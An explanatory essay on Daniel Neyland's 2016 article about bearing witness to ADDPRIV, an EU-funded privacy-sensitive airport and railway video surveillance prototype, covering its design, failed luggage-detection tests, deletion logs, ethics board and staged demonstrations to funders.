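# Daniel Neyland's "Bearing Account-able Witness to the Ethical Algorithmic System" (2016)

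## What the article argues and what it means by "account-able"

*Bearing Account-able Witness to the Ethical Algorithmic System* is an article by the sociologist Daniel Neyland about an attempt to build a video-surveillance system that would intrude less on the people it films. Neyland asks how outsiders could question such a system while its designers were still working on it. The article appeared in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, a journal of science and technology studies (STS), online on 29 July 2015 and in print in January 2016 (volume 41, issue 1, pages 50–76). STS is the social study of how people make and use science and technology.

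Neyland uses ethnography, the long, close observation of people at work or in daily life, often while taking part in what they do. The University of Bristol's page *Professor Daniel Neyland* lists him as professor of digital futures and includes airports, biometrics, parking and signposts among his earlier subjects. He was at Goldsmiths, University of London, when he returned to the surveillance project in a book, *The Everyday Life of an Algorithm* (2019).

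Neyland treats "accountable" and "account-able", the hyphenated form in the article's title, as separate terms with separate histories. Much of the argument is an attempt to get from one to the other.

### The project and its three aims

The work began when a coordinator preparing a bid for European research money emailed Neyland, who had studied surveillance before. The coordinator asked him to oversee the ethics of a new "algorithmic," "smart" and "ethical" video system and to assess it independently. Neyland says this independence was partial, because the project would pay for the research, though the project team would have no say in its results.

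The partners asked for anonymity, so they appear under invented names. SkyPort owns and operates two large city airports, and StateTrack is a large state railway. Both were to test and use the system. TechFirm is a large technology company, and Consultor, a Spanish consultancy, managed the project. Two teams of computer scientists, one at a British university and one at a Polish one, did much of the technical work. The European Union's 7th Framework Programme for research awarded the project €2.8 million, about $3.1 million at the mid-2015 exchange rate.

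The article leaves out the project's name as well, but its acknowledgements give the grant number, 261653, which belongs to a project called ADDPRIV. CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, also lists the article among ADDPRIV's publications, on a page titled with the project's full name, *Automatic Data relevancy Discrimination for a PRIVacy-sensitive video surveillance*.

The coordinator had written three ethical aims into the bid. The system should show its operators, the staff who watch the cameras, less video than an ordinary system does. It should automatically delete the vast majority of its recordings, perhaps 95%. And it should do both by putting existing software to new use, without new algorithms or surveillance networks. According to Neyland, the coordinator meant these aims to address current worries about privacy and about data that organisations never delete. The EU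 was then redrafting its data protection rules, and a "right to be forgotten" was under discussion.

ADDPRIV's official record matches the first two aims better than the third. The objective listed on CORDIS is to limit the viewing and storage of unnecessary data. But according to the same statement, algorithms for finding a suspect's images across many cameras "will be developed", and CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* describes the project's "novel algorithms operating on existing multi-camera networks". So the partners kept to existing cameras but, by their own official description, not to existing algorithms. Some of the mismatch may be a matter of wording, since the partners adapted their event detectors from an earlier EU project, INDECT, and had reason to stress novelty in a report to their funder. Still, the third aim is best read as a promise in a bid rather than a description of the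 system the partners ended up with.

### Why a doubt about technology makes accountability harder

Neyland starts from the many claims other people were making about algorithms. The sociologist David Beer wrote in 2009 that algorithms can "impact directly on individual lives", and Scott Lash wrote in 2007 that power is "increasingly in the algorithm". Kevin Slavin told a TED audience in 2011: "We're writing things we can no longer read." In *Governing Algorithms* (2013), Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz called algorithms "somewhat of a modern myth" and collected examples of such claims, including one that algorithms had already composed symphonies as moving as Beethoven's.

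Neyland calls this way of talking the "compelling drama". It combines the claim that algorithms shape people's lives with the claim that nobody can read them. If both are true, nobody can call algorithms to account, and governing them looks hopeless too, since he treats accountability as a step that comes before governance. He uses "accountability" here roughly as Nick Diakopoulos and others did in 2013, to mean that people subject to an algorithm's decisions can call into question the algorithm, its authorship and its consequences.

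Science and technology studies (STS) gives reasons to distrust dramatic accounts of algorithms. Researchers in the field have long refused to credit a technology with one fixed set of traits, and they doubt that any technology acts alone. On this view, which Neyland takes from Bruno Latour and John Law among others, what a machine can do results from its relations with such things as budgets, managers, other machines and the people who use it. Neyland calls his version of this attitude "deflationary". He watches for claims made on behalf of a technology and doesn't take them for granted. He adds that technologies do have consequences, but that many relations together produce those consequences, which can change.

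In the opening chapter of his later book, Neyland prints one of the project's algorithms, a rule for spotting abandoned luggage. If the system identifies an object as luggage, and the object is separate from a person by more than a set distance for more than a set time, the system issues an alert. Anyone can follow the rule, but it has no effect at an airport without cameras, other software and an operator.

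This is a good argument against the idea that power sits inside the algorithm, but a much weaker one against the complaint about secrecy. Neyland could print the rule because he had a place inside the project, which a passenger walking under the cameras did not. A rule with four conditions is also not much like a large commercial algorithm, whose value, as the book acknowledges, often depends on the owner keeping its contents hidden. Neyland grants, too, that reading the rule is not enough to hold anyone to account for it, since its effects depend on everything the partners connect it to.

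Neyland sees two difficulties in holding a surveillance system to account if the STS view is right and the system has no fixed character.

One problem is that accountability usually produces an account, such as an audit or an assessor's report. A single account more or less fixes the system's traits in place. If the designers change the software the following month, the report describes a version that no longer exists, but it may still circulate as the truth about the system.

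An assessor may also want to predict where a technology is heading and judge it on that prediction. This treats the technology's future as settled and holds the algorithm responsible for it, even though the decisions of programmers and airport managers will determine that future. Neyland criticizes this as "a kind of literal algorithmic accountability".

### Why he set aside the two standard kinds of ethical assessment

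These difficulties explain why Neyland, hired by a project to assess its ethics, decided against both of the usual approaches. Consequentialist ethics judges a technology by its results, and deontological ethics judges it by whether it conforms to a set of principles. (Neyland cites a 2013 conference paper by Christian Sandvig and colleagues for a discussion of the two.) He argues that both would have required him to attribute fixed characteristics and a fixed path of development to the system before anyone had tested it.

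Neyland also argues, in a note, that if an assessor waits for the consequences to become clear, the designers will already have made most or perhaps all of their decisions, including some that are ethically important. He also thought that nobody had yet worked out ethical principles and standards for this area. He felt that the project later confirmed his view. When the partners decided that the system should look for abandoned luggage, he found it hard to say whether that choice would have any clear consequence or satisfy any principle.

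The argument against judging a system by its consequences is stronger than the argument against judging it by principles. Nobody can observe the effects of a system that does not exist yet, and by the time they can, it is often too late to object usefully. Principles can be applied while the system is still changing. An assessor can apply "keep no footage longer than necessary" to this month's version and again to next month's. The project's three aims worked in much this way, and Neyland describes them as one basis for holding the system to account.

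ADDPRIV finished with a list of principles. The CORDIS report describes an "ethics scoreboard" of ten legal principles and six further ethical ones, which the project used in its assessment. The same report repeats Neyland's objection to consequentialist and deontological theories, and it calls a single set of principles inappropriate because ethical issues vary with how people set up and use a system. It avoids the apparent contradiction by treating the sixteen principles as a starting point that needs continual updating. That position is reasonable, but it is much milder than a rejection of principles, since it rules out only a one-off check against a fixed list.

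Neyland proposed to the partners an ethnography that would run alongside the project. He worried that even this could go wrong in the same way if it produced a single "snapshot" of some algorithmic activity and so fixed the system's character. He needed to observe something that would stay interesting as the design changed. He decided to study how the system was expected to make sense of an airport or a station, and how it did so, drawing on a branch of sociology concerned with sense-making.

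### Garfinkel's hyphen

Ethnomethodology is the study of the methods people use to make everyday activity intelligible to one another. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel (1917–2011) founded the field. According to vom Lehn's *Ethnomethodology* (2017), he introduced the word in 1954, in a paper with Saul Mendlovitz on how jurors make their talk recognisable as a jury's deliberation. Much of sociology at the time explained orderly behaviour by norms that people follow. Garfinkel thought that rules were too general to settle what anyone should do in a particular situation, and that people produce order as they go along, by acting in ways that others can recognise.

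The term "account-able" comes from ethnomethodology. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), Garfinkel argued that people make an everyday setting account-able through the same activities that produce it. He used the term to mean "observable-reportable", which means that other competent people who are present can see, and could say, what an action is. Vom Lehn notes that people seldom have to say what they are doing, because the way they act usually makes it plain.

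A queue shows how this works. Garfinkel and Livingston (2003), in *Phenomenal field properties of order in formatted queues and their neglected standing*, observed that people in a service line constantly position themselves to exhibit an order of service. For example, a woman walks into a post office, sees some people in a line facing the counter, and stands behind the last of them without anyone explaining anything to her. She uses the same know-how to see the queue as to stand in it. The next arrival can tell from her position where the queue ends, so by joining the queue she has also, in effect, reported it. If she stops a couple of metres short to read a leaflet, somebody will ask whether she is waiting, because her position no longer makes clear what she is doing.

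Neyland draws two meanings from the term. An account-able action can be inspected as an account of some matter, such as "I am waiting my turn". It also demonstrates competence by showing that the person knows how such things are done. Ethnomethodologists have applied the idea to workplaces, studying, for example, how staff keep records and follow instructions. Graham Button and Wes Sharrock argued in 1998 that people in an organisation act so that colleagues can recognise what they do as competent work there.

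Account-ability exists between competent participants from moment to moment, and a post office queue can have it even when the post office is not accountable. The queue may be in perfect order while the manager has closed two of the three counters, and a customer who has waited forty minutes may have nobody to ask why. Accountability begins when the people affected, or others acting for them, can ask that question and get an answer.

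Neyland suggests that a system is not necessarily easier to hold accountable because people can see it. He compares the project's software with speed cameras on British roads. Drivers can see a speed camera, and it reminds them to slow down, whereas passengers would not normally notice that algorithms were sorting the video. But he doubts that drivers know much about how the authorities have set up the cameras, or that this knowledge plays much part in making the cameras accountable.

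Neyland applies Garfinkel's idea to the project, where his main object of study is what he calls the "account-able order" of the algorithmic system. He means the practices by which the system, its designers and its operators together make sense of a scene under surveillance. The software produces outputs, and staff must be able to recognise them as sensible reports of what is happening in the station and act on them. Neyland insists that the algorithm does none of this alone. He also expects that introducing it will change the order, because operators who work from the software's selections will make sense of a departure hall differently from operators who watch it on a wall of screens.

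### How the two terms connect

Garfinkel's approach is a strange choice for an ethics assessment because ethnomethodologists, as vom Lehn explains, aim to stay "indifferent" to the practical and political problems of the people they study. They ask how participants produce order, not whether that order treats anyone badly. Such a study could describe in detail how software and staff come to identify a bag as suspicious without helping its owner. Neyland recognises that ethnomethodologists look at sense-making from moment to moment, while calls for algorithmic accountability start from the needs of people whom an algorithm may affect.

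Neyland connects the two senses of accountability through Suchman, Blomberg and Trigg's *Working Artefacts* (2002), a study of prototypes. They treat a prototype as an exploratory technology that its makers design to bring different interests and working practices into line. Neyland takes from them the point that people at work hold one another responsible for acting intelligibly, within established "orders of accountability". The same action can therefore involve both senses. A programmer who shows SkyPort's staff a draft of the operators' screen has to make it intelligible to them on the spot and also keep it consistent with the promises in the bid.

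From this Neyland concludes that the two kinds of account "might intersect", and that a detailed study of the account-able order "might assist" people who want to question the system. He is right to hedge. He draws on Suchman and colleagues for the point that the two occur together at work, but it does not follow that describing one improves the other.

There is a fair argument that knowing how the system works helps people question it. Someone who knows only that the cameras "detect suspicious behaviour" can object in general terms and will probably get a general reply. If they also know that the software flags a bag after a set distance and time, and that an operator then decides what to do, they can ask who chose the distance and what happens to the footage when the operator dismisses the alert. This knowledge still has to reach someone with standing to ask. Neyland therefore proposed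 an ethics board that would hear his findings and question the project. In the conclusion, he concedes that studying account-ability "did nothing on its own to address questions of accountability".

The accounts that take up most of the article describe a place, rather than the software's own workings. From an alert about a suitcase, an operator learns something about the departure hall, but not how the software came to class that shape as a suitcase. The phrase "account-able algorithmic system" can sound like a name for software that explains itself, and designers of interactive programs have proposed something similar, borrowing the notion of an account from ethnomethodology. In note 18, Neyland lists "an exploration of the possibility" that the system might produce accounts of its own actions, along with public demonstrations and a reporting structure for the computer scientists, but he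 chooses the ethics board as his illustrative case. The closest the system comes to reporting on itself is an automatic log of deletions, which TechFirm's staff discussed as a way to show data protection officers that the footage had really been deleted.

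## How the surveillance system was designed and how it performed in tests

Neyland followed the project through its three years, gathering evidence from meetings, telephone calls, emails, project documents and tests of the software. According to his book, a diagram of the system was usually on a screen during design meetings, and one of the computer scientists altered it on a laptop while the others talked. The computer scientists proposed each component, and staff of the transport companies, SkyPort and StateTrack, accepted it or objected.

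This kind of evidence is good for explaining why a design changed, but it includes few measurements. The most striking measurement, from a test at the airport, appears only in the book.

### Three rules for what operators should see

The coordinator left it to SkyPort and StateTrack to define which moments of video were "relevant". Together with the computer scientists, they chose three kinds of event: intrusion, counter-flow and abandoned luggage. The two companies said they based the choice on accident and crime statistics. Intrusion means crossing a line drawn digitally across the camera's view, for example at the edge of the train tracks. Counter-flow means moving the wrong way, such as back through airport security.

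Before it could apply any of these rules, the software had to find people and bags in the picture. The computer scientists mapped the empty airport and station so that the software could subtract the fixed background and examine what was left. It used about 200 features to compare the outline of each remaining object with models of people, luggage, cleaners' trolleys and so on. It then drew a rectangle around the object and recorded its size, position, direction and speed. The team ruled out recognising people by their faces or their walk, partly because this would have taken too much computing power. The system therefore followed human-sized shapes without trying to identify anyone.

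Rectangular outlines were accurate enough to detect intrusion and counter-flow. Detecting abandoned luggage was harder because the software had to identify when a person and a bag had separated, which required a much closer outline of both.

Neyland and Möllers set out the luggage rule step by step in *Algorithmic IF…THEN rules and the conditions and consequences of power*. The software first has to detect a new object inside the monitored area, classify it as luggage and register that it has separated from a person. It then checks the distance and time against their thresholds. *Bearing Account-able Witness to the Ethical Algorithmic System* gives sample thresholds of 2 or 10 metres and 10 or 60 seconds.

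Suppose a traveller puts down her suitcase and stands 5 metres away for 30 seconds to read the departure board. The system issues an alert only if she exceeds both the distance and time limits. She would trigger one with limits of 2 metres and 10 seconds, but not with 10 metres and 60 seconds, 2 metres and 60 seconds, or 10 metres and 10 seconds. So whoever chooses the two numbers decides whether an ordinary way of waiting at an airport counts as suspicious. The values seem to be illustrations rather than settings the team had agreed on, since the book gives the time limit as 30 seconds or a minute.

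### The operators' complaint

To show operators less, the computer scientists replaced the usual bank of monitors with a list of text alerts. An operator could click on an alert, watch the few seconds of video that had caused it, and tag the event as relevant or irrelevant. Operators would not see the rest of the footage.

The operators and their managers complained when they saw this. Their work had depended on seeing as much as possible, and now they might get only a picture of a bag. They wanted to know who had left it, when, and where that person had gone. Their objection was reasonable, because a bag whose owner is buying coffee nearby calls for a different response from one whose owner has just left on a train, and the two look the same in a cropped image.

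The British computer scientists offered a solution from an earlier project, and it became the route reconstruction component. It started from the person or object in the alert and worked backwards and forwards through other cameras' recordings. To go backwards, the software looked up the most popular routes to that spot and the average time people took to walk from the previous camera. If that walk usually took 40 seconds, it searched the previous camera's footage from about 40 seconds earlier for a shape of similar size, adjusting for how fast the person was moving. It showed the operator the most likely matches, the operator accepted or rejected them, and the search continued from there. The computer scientists called the resulting string of clips a "sausage" of data. According to the partners' final report on CORDIS, the software also compared what people looked like and ranked the possible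 tracks.

To prepare the system, the team had to measure the floor space in front of the cameras and convert pixels into centimetres, because a person close to one camera fills more of the picture than the same person far from another. They also needed a database of popular routes, which they could build only by recording how people moved through the building. According to the article, operators would see much less, but the system needed far more data than before to run.

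Some of the extra data, such as a map of the walls or a model of a suitcase, do no harm to passengers. Records of how people move are more sensitive, and the software produced them even for people who never set off an alert. Route reconstruction also gave the partners a reason to keep everyone's footage for a while, because any passenger might later turn out to have been walking with the owner of an abandoned bag. In their final report, the partners describe the scenes they need for this purpose as "apparently irrelevant". The cameras still recorded passengers as much as before, so passengers gained privacy mainly because fewer people would watch the video and the system would keep it for less time.

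### Deletion after 24 hours

Neyland helped decide how long to keep the footage. He had studied data protection law in the participating countries, and he suggested deleting all irrelevant video and its associated data every 24 hours, in line with Italian principles. Operators would have 24 hours to reconstruct a route. The system would keep footage they had tagged as relevant until they no longer needed it.

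The partners disagreed about what should count as deletion. On most computers, deleting a file removes the user's route to it but leaves the data in place, where someone may be able to recover them. The computer scientists were content with this standard method, which was simple and available. The coordinators wanted the system to overwrite the data, partly because they hoped to sell the system to firms that would soon have to comply with stricter European data rules. The ethics board supported them. The coordinators chose overwriting, the harder method, along with an automatic log as evidence that the system had carried it out.

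### 2,654 alerts in six hours

In an early phase of testing, none of the system's components could exchange data because one partner was using an obsolete protocol. The team sent 114 emails about the problem in March 2013 alone.

The most informative test came later, on live video at the airport. The operators estimated that they would normally flag about six items in six hours that might be lost or abandoned luggage. To show that the new system could do at least as well, the team ran it for six hours before the operators arrived for a demonstration. It produced 2,654 luggage alerts, about one every eight seconds, and the team had to give this result to the operators' manager.

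The computer scientists assumed that around 2,648 of the 2,654 alerts were wrong. They subtracted the expected six from the total, and nobody had time to count the actual errors. The estimate is right only if there were six unattended bags that day and the software found all of them. The test therefore did not measure how many bags the software missed.

Even if the operators' estimate was ten times too low and the software correctly flagged 60 bags, once each, about 98% of the alerts would still have been false.

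The team later checked a random sample of the alerts and found that the software had flagged shiny surfaces, parts of walls, two people hugging and someone reading the departure board as abandoned luggage. Neyland does not report the size of the sample or what share of its alerts were wrong.

These examples suggest that the errors arose before the software applied the luggage rule. The rule works on objects that the software has already classified as luggage. Stricter thresholds would probably not have helped much with a wall, because a wall never moves and anyone who walks past it is soon more than 10 metres away. The map of the empty airport should have excluded walls and floors, but it sometimes failed to, and the project never fully resolved why.

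The computer scientists found that the software worked better with high cameras, even lighting, floors that didn't shine and few people about. Glare from the airport's polished floors was a persistent problem, and they had to develop the code further to deal with it. They described this as the algorithms "learning", which took tens of hours of video. Even so, when the team rehearsed for its final demonstration to the project's funders, the luggage rule seemed to work every time in only one small, precisely defined spot.

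False alerts on this scale would also have defeated the purpose of the text alerts. Each alert came with several seconds of video, so an operator who opened them all would have had a new clip to watch every eight seconds, which is close to watching a monitor for the whole shift. If the operator ignored the alerts instead, they would have missed any real abandoned bag.

### What the deletion log could prove

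The erasing software had three parts. One listed the files due for deletion, another overwrote them and checked the result against the list, and the third logged the file names, the time taken and the method of overwriting. An administrator could then compare the amount deleted with the amount of video that passed through the system in an average day, and look for anything left behind.

In live tests at the airport, the software failed to collect some of the video frames and associated data it should have erased, leaving orphan files on the system. The log recorded repeated partial failures. The computer scientists could clear everything with the standard, insecure method or corrupt the data by hand, but they could not achieve the complete, automatic secure deletion that the coordinators had hoped to sell.

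This was a partial success because the log provided evidence about deletion, as intended, although the evidence was unwelcome. A log that records failures is believable because nobody has an obvious motive to invent them.

A log with no failures would prove much less. If the software leaves a frame off its list of files to delete, a check against that list will not reveal that the frame still exists. Comparing totals would also miss small remainders. Nine cameras each recording 15 frames a second, the rate the computer scientists considered ideal, would produce about 11.7 million frames a day. If a thousand frames survived, the shortfall would be less than 0.01% of the total, too small to notice against a daily average, but it would amount to more than a minute of video from one camera. To rule this out, someone would have to search the drives directly, preferably someone outside the company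 running the system.

Nobody can tell from a deletion log whether someone copied the footage before the system erased it, or whether the system was right to keep the rest. For example, if the software misclassifies an embracing couple as a suitcase and an operator tags the clip as relevant by mistake, the system keeps the clip and the log is still correct.

### The official version

In their final report, the partners describe the log as "certifying" that the erasure has been carried out correctly. They also describe a different storage arrangement, in which two drives take turns recording for 24 hours. While one records, the system copies the relevant frames from the other to a third, permanent drive and then erases the other completely. This might well have solved the problem of orphan files, since wiping a whole drive does not require a complete list of its contents. But the partners give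 no test results for this arrangement, and they don't mention orphan files.

They are just as brief about detection. The report on CORDIS says the system identifies "in a precise and reliable manner" the footage that nobody needs to store, and a leaflet from ADDPRIV promises an "automatic, accurate and reliable" selection. The report mentions tests with nine cameras in the airport's arrivals area, during which the partners identified and solved "several issues", but it gives no error rates or alert counts. It also estimates that less than 1% of footage is useful for fighting crime, a figure the leaflet calls "empirically proven".

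The software may have improved after the test with 2,654 alerts, since the partners kept adjusting it, but Neyland gives little reason to think it improved enough. When the team later let the algorithms run unaided at the airport, the results were still disappointing, and a month before the final demonstration the partners were worried that luggage detection would not work live. The coordinators themselves stopped treating technical performance as the system's main selling point. The description of the system as "precise and reliable" is therefore better understood as promotion than as a finding.

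Neyland worked on the project himself. He, McCarthy and O'Mahony wrote an 82-page report on it for the European Union, *Report assessing the likely impact of this system on end user organisations* (2014).

The partners' phrase "novel algorithms" is more accurate. The early plan was to "drop" finished software into the camera networks, but the partners acknowledge in the final report that adapting the event detectors took "big efforts", and they describe several further algorithms they developed for route reconstruction.

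In the final report, the partners also claim that limiting the operators' role eliminates a form of discrimination found in studies of control rooms, where operators pay more attention to some minorities for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. The software may have reduced this problem, because it selected events by shape and movement. But an operator still watched each clip and decided whether the person in it deserved a closer look, and the report includes no test of whether those decisions were fair.

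One ethnography of one prototype can refute a general claim of reliability, because a single bad failure under ordinary conditions is enough. It can't establish an error rate for video surveillance in general, or even for this system on another day, and the technology has changed a great deal since the early 2010s. The dispute over the text alerts probably applies to other systems too. Operators who have to act on an alert will want to know what happened before and after it, and they can find out only if the system has kept recordings of people who did nothing to attract attention.

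## The ethnographer as witness before the ethics board

Nobody at the design meetings spoke for the people who walked under the cameras without attracting attention. Neyland's remedy was an ethics board of outsiders. He would describe to them how the system made sense of the airport and the station, and they would ask questions "on behalf of future data subjects", as he puts it in the book, meaning the people whose data the system would handle.

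The board also had to solve a problem with Neyland's own role. At the outset, the partners had asked how he could assess the project while working inside it, since they thought assessment was a job for an outsider. He answered that he would alternate between working with the computer scientists and working with the board.

### What the board asked and what changed

Neyland assembled a board of seven people: a member of the European Parliament who was working on the EU's new data protection rules, two representatives of national data protection authorities, two academics who specialised in privacy, and two members of civil liberties groups. The board met three times during the three-year project, first after about ten months.

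The partners set up a second advisory board for the system's future users. According to CORDIS, its members came from the police, an association for electronic evidence and the two transport companies. Neither board's member list includes anyone from a passengers' group or a trade union, although Neyland mentions trade union concerns among the issues that led to changes in the system. The partners also held four workshops and 25 interviews with industry, police, regulators, campaigners and others, and they say members of the public took part in their ethics research. This only slightly weakens the objection that nobody consulted the people on camera, because the partners don't report how many members of the public took part or what they said.

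At the board's first meeting, Neyland presented his study of the account-able order. One of the academics welcomed it, saying that for a social scientist "it is not enough to have just an abstract account". The data protection officials then asked whether the system needed a lot of prior data, whether it needed more than before, whether it profiled people, and how long it would hold the features of someone an operator had tagged as a suspect.

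The question about prior data exposed a weakness, since route reconstruction depended on records of how everyone moved through the building. A member who had read only the bid, which promised a system that would show less and store less, would have had little reason to raise the question.

The board's questions went into its minutes and public reports, and the partners' responses came back to the second meeting. In *Bearing Account-able Witness to the Ethical Algorithmic System*, Neyland connects these questions and responses with two design decisions. The computer scientists would prevent anyone from loading information about a person into the system in advance, such as body measurements that might allow it to track them. Along with the video, they would also delete the data the software generated about each human-sized shape, so that individual profiles could not build up.

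It is hard to tell how much these decisions changed. Neyland doesn't say whether any partner had wanted to load people's measurements, so the board may have ruled out a feature that nobody was going to build. The decision also left the database of popular routes in place. The commitment to delete the generated data was more substantial, but in the live tests the deletion software left some of it behind.

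The board got its way on overwriting deleted footage, but the coordinators wanted that too. Neither the article nor the book describes the board making the coordinators give up anything they wanted.

Neyland does not report that the board had any power to halt the project or reject a version of the system. The European Commission's *Ethics Advisors and Ethics Advisory Boards* (2023), which updates guidance from 2012, is a useful comparison, though there is no evidence that either version governed this board. The Commission describes such boards as mainly advisory but says they must sometimes be able to use mandatory powers. It also lets them advise the funder to open an ethics check, and it wants projects to consult them before key decisions rather than seek approval afterwards. Neyland's board was weaker, since it first met after ten months and its questions went back to the designers through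 Neyland.

The ethics board's members also wanted different things from it. The data protection officials hoped to "clearly shape the project". One civil liberties member worried that people find it harder to discover "legitimate forms of resistance" as surveillance becomes less visible. Sending questions to the designers is a good way to improve a system, but it offers much less to someone who thinks the airport should not have it at all.

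### A system that would not hold still

Neyland had chosen his method because it could follow a changing design, but he sometimes struggled to keep up. The computer scientists kept altering the code to cope with floor glare, the process they called "learning". The incompatible components took up four long conference calls in a single month, as well as the 114 emails, and further changes followed over frame rates and video compression. In the busiest periods Neyland found it hard to say what the system's "order" was, because even basic matters, such as which components could exchange data, were changing.

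Some of the board's best questions came from these changes. The bid had promised to use existing algorithms, so the board asked at what point an algorithm that programmers had to keep changing to handle a shiny floor became a new one. It also asked how many possible routes the software could generate for an operator before it defeated the aim of reducing data, and whether the system had met its storage aim if orphan files remained.

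Neyland could show the board both the promise about existing software and a later event that put it in doubt. An assessor who visited only at the start would have recorded the promise and had no reason to doubt it. This is good evidence for following a design over time. But the question of when an algorithm becomes new was never settled. Neyland presents it as a continuing focus of discussion, which is reasonable for a researcher but less satisfactory for a regulator who has to decide whether the partners kept their promise.

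### "How can he ensure he remains impartial?"

At the first meeting, Neyland wanted to give the board a "partial" and "modest" account. He took the word "modest" from Donna Haraway, who wrote in 1997 about the "modest witness" of early experimental science, a gentleman whose testimony seemed to report plain facts because he kept himself out of it. Haraway argued that everyone sees from a particular position and that honest witnesses should admit theirs. Neyland did not claim a complete view of the system, because his understanding came from working alongside the people building it.

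The board's members wanted more than this. They expected something like an expert opinion on the technical features and on whether the system was achieving its ethical aims. That was fair, because they met three times in three years and could hardly find out for themselves.

One of the data protection officials also asked what Neyland's role was and how he could remain impartial. The official had good reason to ask, since the project paid for Neyland's research, and he had picked the board and suggested the 24-hour limit on keeping footage. He was therefore describing a design that was partly his own. He also told the board about the system and reported the board's questions to the partners and the public. Neyland is open about this. In a note he points out that he has slipped into writing "we" about the project team, and in the book he calls himself "the algorithm's proxy". He worried that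 his presentations might steer members towards deciding that the system had succeeded or failed.

Under the European Commission's guidance, independent ethics advisers must have no economic interest that could compromise their work. A colleague who is not independent can serve as an "ethics mentor" instead, and Neyland's position was closer to this role. The board members had more distance from the project, but they relied on him for much of what they knew about it.

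Neyland responded by bringing other witnesses into the meetings alongside his own account, including the computer scientists, the transport companies, the technology and the deletion logs. He calls this "distributed witnessing". The sociologist Harry Collins had used the phrase briefly in 1987, but Neyland uses it to mean that several parties share responsibility for testifying about the system and nobody delivers a single agreed verdict.

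This can work well when the witnesses can contradict one another. If a computer scientist tells the board that deletion works but the log records a run of partial failures, members know what to ask about, even if none of them can read the code. In the book's version of this passage, however, Neyland leaves out both the phrase and the deletion logs without explaining why.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. All the witnesses Neyland lists belonged to the project or came out of it, and he mentions no test that the board itself commissioned. Also, when responsibility is shared and nobody gives a verdict, there may be nobody to hold accountable for a mistake. If Neyland had given an expert opinion and been wrong, the board would have known whom to blame.

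Neyland ends the article with three modest lessons. First, studying the account-able order in detail was useful because it replaced a single snapshot with a fuller account. Second, this study did not make the system accountable by itself, and connecting it to the board's questions took time, effort and money. Third, the connection raised new questions for the project, but someone had to manage the different views carefully. He offers all this as "one possible means" for future work. None of the lessons covers what happens when the evidence before the witnesses is misleading, which is what the book describes.

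### The footage that flattered the system

The bid had promised demonstrations to ethics experts, the staff who would use the system and the funders. Neyland ran the demonstrations for ethics experts and held further sessions at three conferences. He could not show live video away from the airport and the station, and data protection concerns ruled out recordings of passengers who had not consented. Project members therefore acted out suspicious behaviour for the camera, and Neyland told his audiences that they had done so.

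Neyland also showed the experts on the ethics board recordings of the software drawing boxes around the right people and bags and issuing the right alerts. He told them that the recordings were more or less realistic, and he believed this until the live airport test produced 2,654 luggage alerts. He later learned from the computer scientists that they could manage the system's accuracy by controlling the footage they fed it. The recordings came from favourable conditions. Neyland describes himself as naive for having thought that nobody was managing what the audience saw.

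Neyland judges his own demonstrations using another idea from Collins, who wrote in 1988 about a public test of a flask for carrying nuclear waste. Collins argued that the audience was watching a display of virtuosity rather than an experiment, because they saw none of the rehearsals or judgements behind it. Neyland concludes that his demonstrations were also displays of virtuosity.

This is a serious problem for distributed witnessing. The experts had a video, the software's recorded responses and the testimony of an ethnographer who had spent a long time with the project. These were consistent only because they all depended on the same selected footage. More witnesses of this sort would have increased the experts' confidence without giving them any new information.

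It is unclear whether the ethics board saw these recordings. The experts were much the same mix as the board, including academics, data protection officers, politicians and members of civil liberties organisations, and according to the article the board watched demonstrations of the technology. But at the end of the book Neyland mentions the board and "later" ethical demonstrations separately. It is therefore uncertain what the board knew about accuracy. None of the members' questions that he reports is about how often the system was wrong. This matters a good deal to passengers, because every false luggage alert gives an operator a clip of somebody who may only have hugged a friend.

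Neyland wanted to tell the experts about the airport test because he thought nobody could separate the system's ethics from how well it worked. He doesn't report whether he told them.

### The staged suitcase

After the failed test, the team met to plan the demonstration for the funders. One computer scientist said the system did not work well enough and they should use recorded data. When nobody replied, he asked the coordinator, "do you want to tell the truth?" After another silence, the coordinator set out a plan. The airport demonstration would be live, but the team would show the station through an "idealised" recording and tell the reviewers there was not enough time to switch the system over from the airport.

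For the station, the team used recorded video and recorded responses from the software. Recording the responses allowed the computer scientists to keep only the correct ones.

The live demonstration took more work. The team picked a quiet time of day, since people walking past a bag might interfere with detection. They wrapped a suitcase in yellow printed paper to see if a bright object would be easier to detect, but it made little difference. Someone suggested an orange high-visibility vest, but the coordinator rejected it for the final review because it would look suspicious. They eventually found the one small spot where the luggage rule worked every time, discussed marking it with tape that the camera would not pick up, and spent two days rehearsing with an airport employee who would leave the bag there.

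At the last preparation meeting, Neyland said that this was hard to reconcile with accountability and transparency. The team agreed to tell the funders that the person leaving the bag worked for the airport and that the abandonment was staged, and to instruct him in front of them.

This is probably the best argument for having an ethnographer inside the project. An outside board that met three times would probably not have heard about the yellow paper or the tape, and it could not have objected in time. Neyland could do both because he was close to the team, which was also why the data protection official had doubted his impartiality. But he is the only source for his own intervention.

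The disclosed facts that Neyland lists also concern only the staging of one scene. He doesn't say whether the team told the funders about the 2,654 alerts, the search for a spot that worked, or the selection of responses for the station recording. Someone who knew only that an employee had left the bag on purpose could still have believed that the software would find a bag that really had been abandoned anywhere in the hall.

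### Sixteen principles and no published scores

The project also scored the system, but Neyland doesn't mention this in the article. According to CORDIS, the partners completed their "ethics scoreboard" of ten legal and six ethical principles after discussions at the first two board meetings. They used it in the ethical assessment and presented preliminary results at the last meeting. The scoreboard looks much closer to the verdict the board had asked for than anything Neyland describes.

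A scoreboard that assessors keep revising is compatible with his doubts about fixed principles, and the partners say they developed theirs in "constant connection" with the technology. But people who write the criteria while they build the system may settle on criteria that the system can meet, and the partners had been building this one for well over ten months when they finished the scoreboard. They could have reduced that risk by publishing an early draft and recording each change.

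The timing also made it hard to use the scoreboard repeatedly. The board helped to write the criteria at its first two meetings and saw results only at its third, so it had no later meeting at which to ask what the partners had done about a poor score. The scoreboard may have come close to the one-off assessment that Neyland had wanted to avoid.

The partners' final summary gives no score for any of the sixteen principles. ADDPRIV's leaflet promotes the system as one that respects privacy through ethical indicators "determined by data protection and privacy experts". A transport company reading it would learn that experts had helped to set the indicators, but not whether the system met them.

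## How other researchers approach algorithmic accountability

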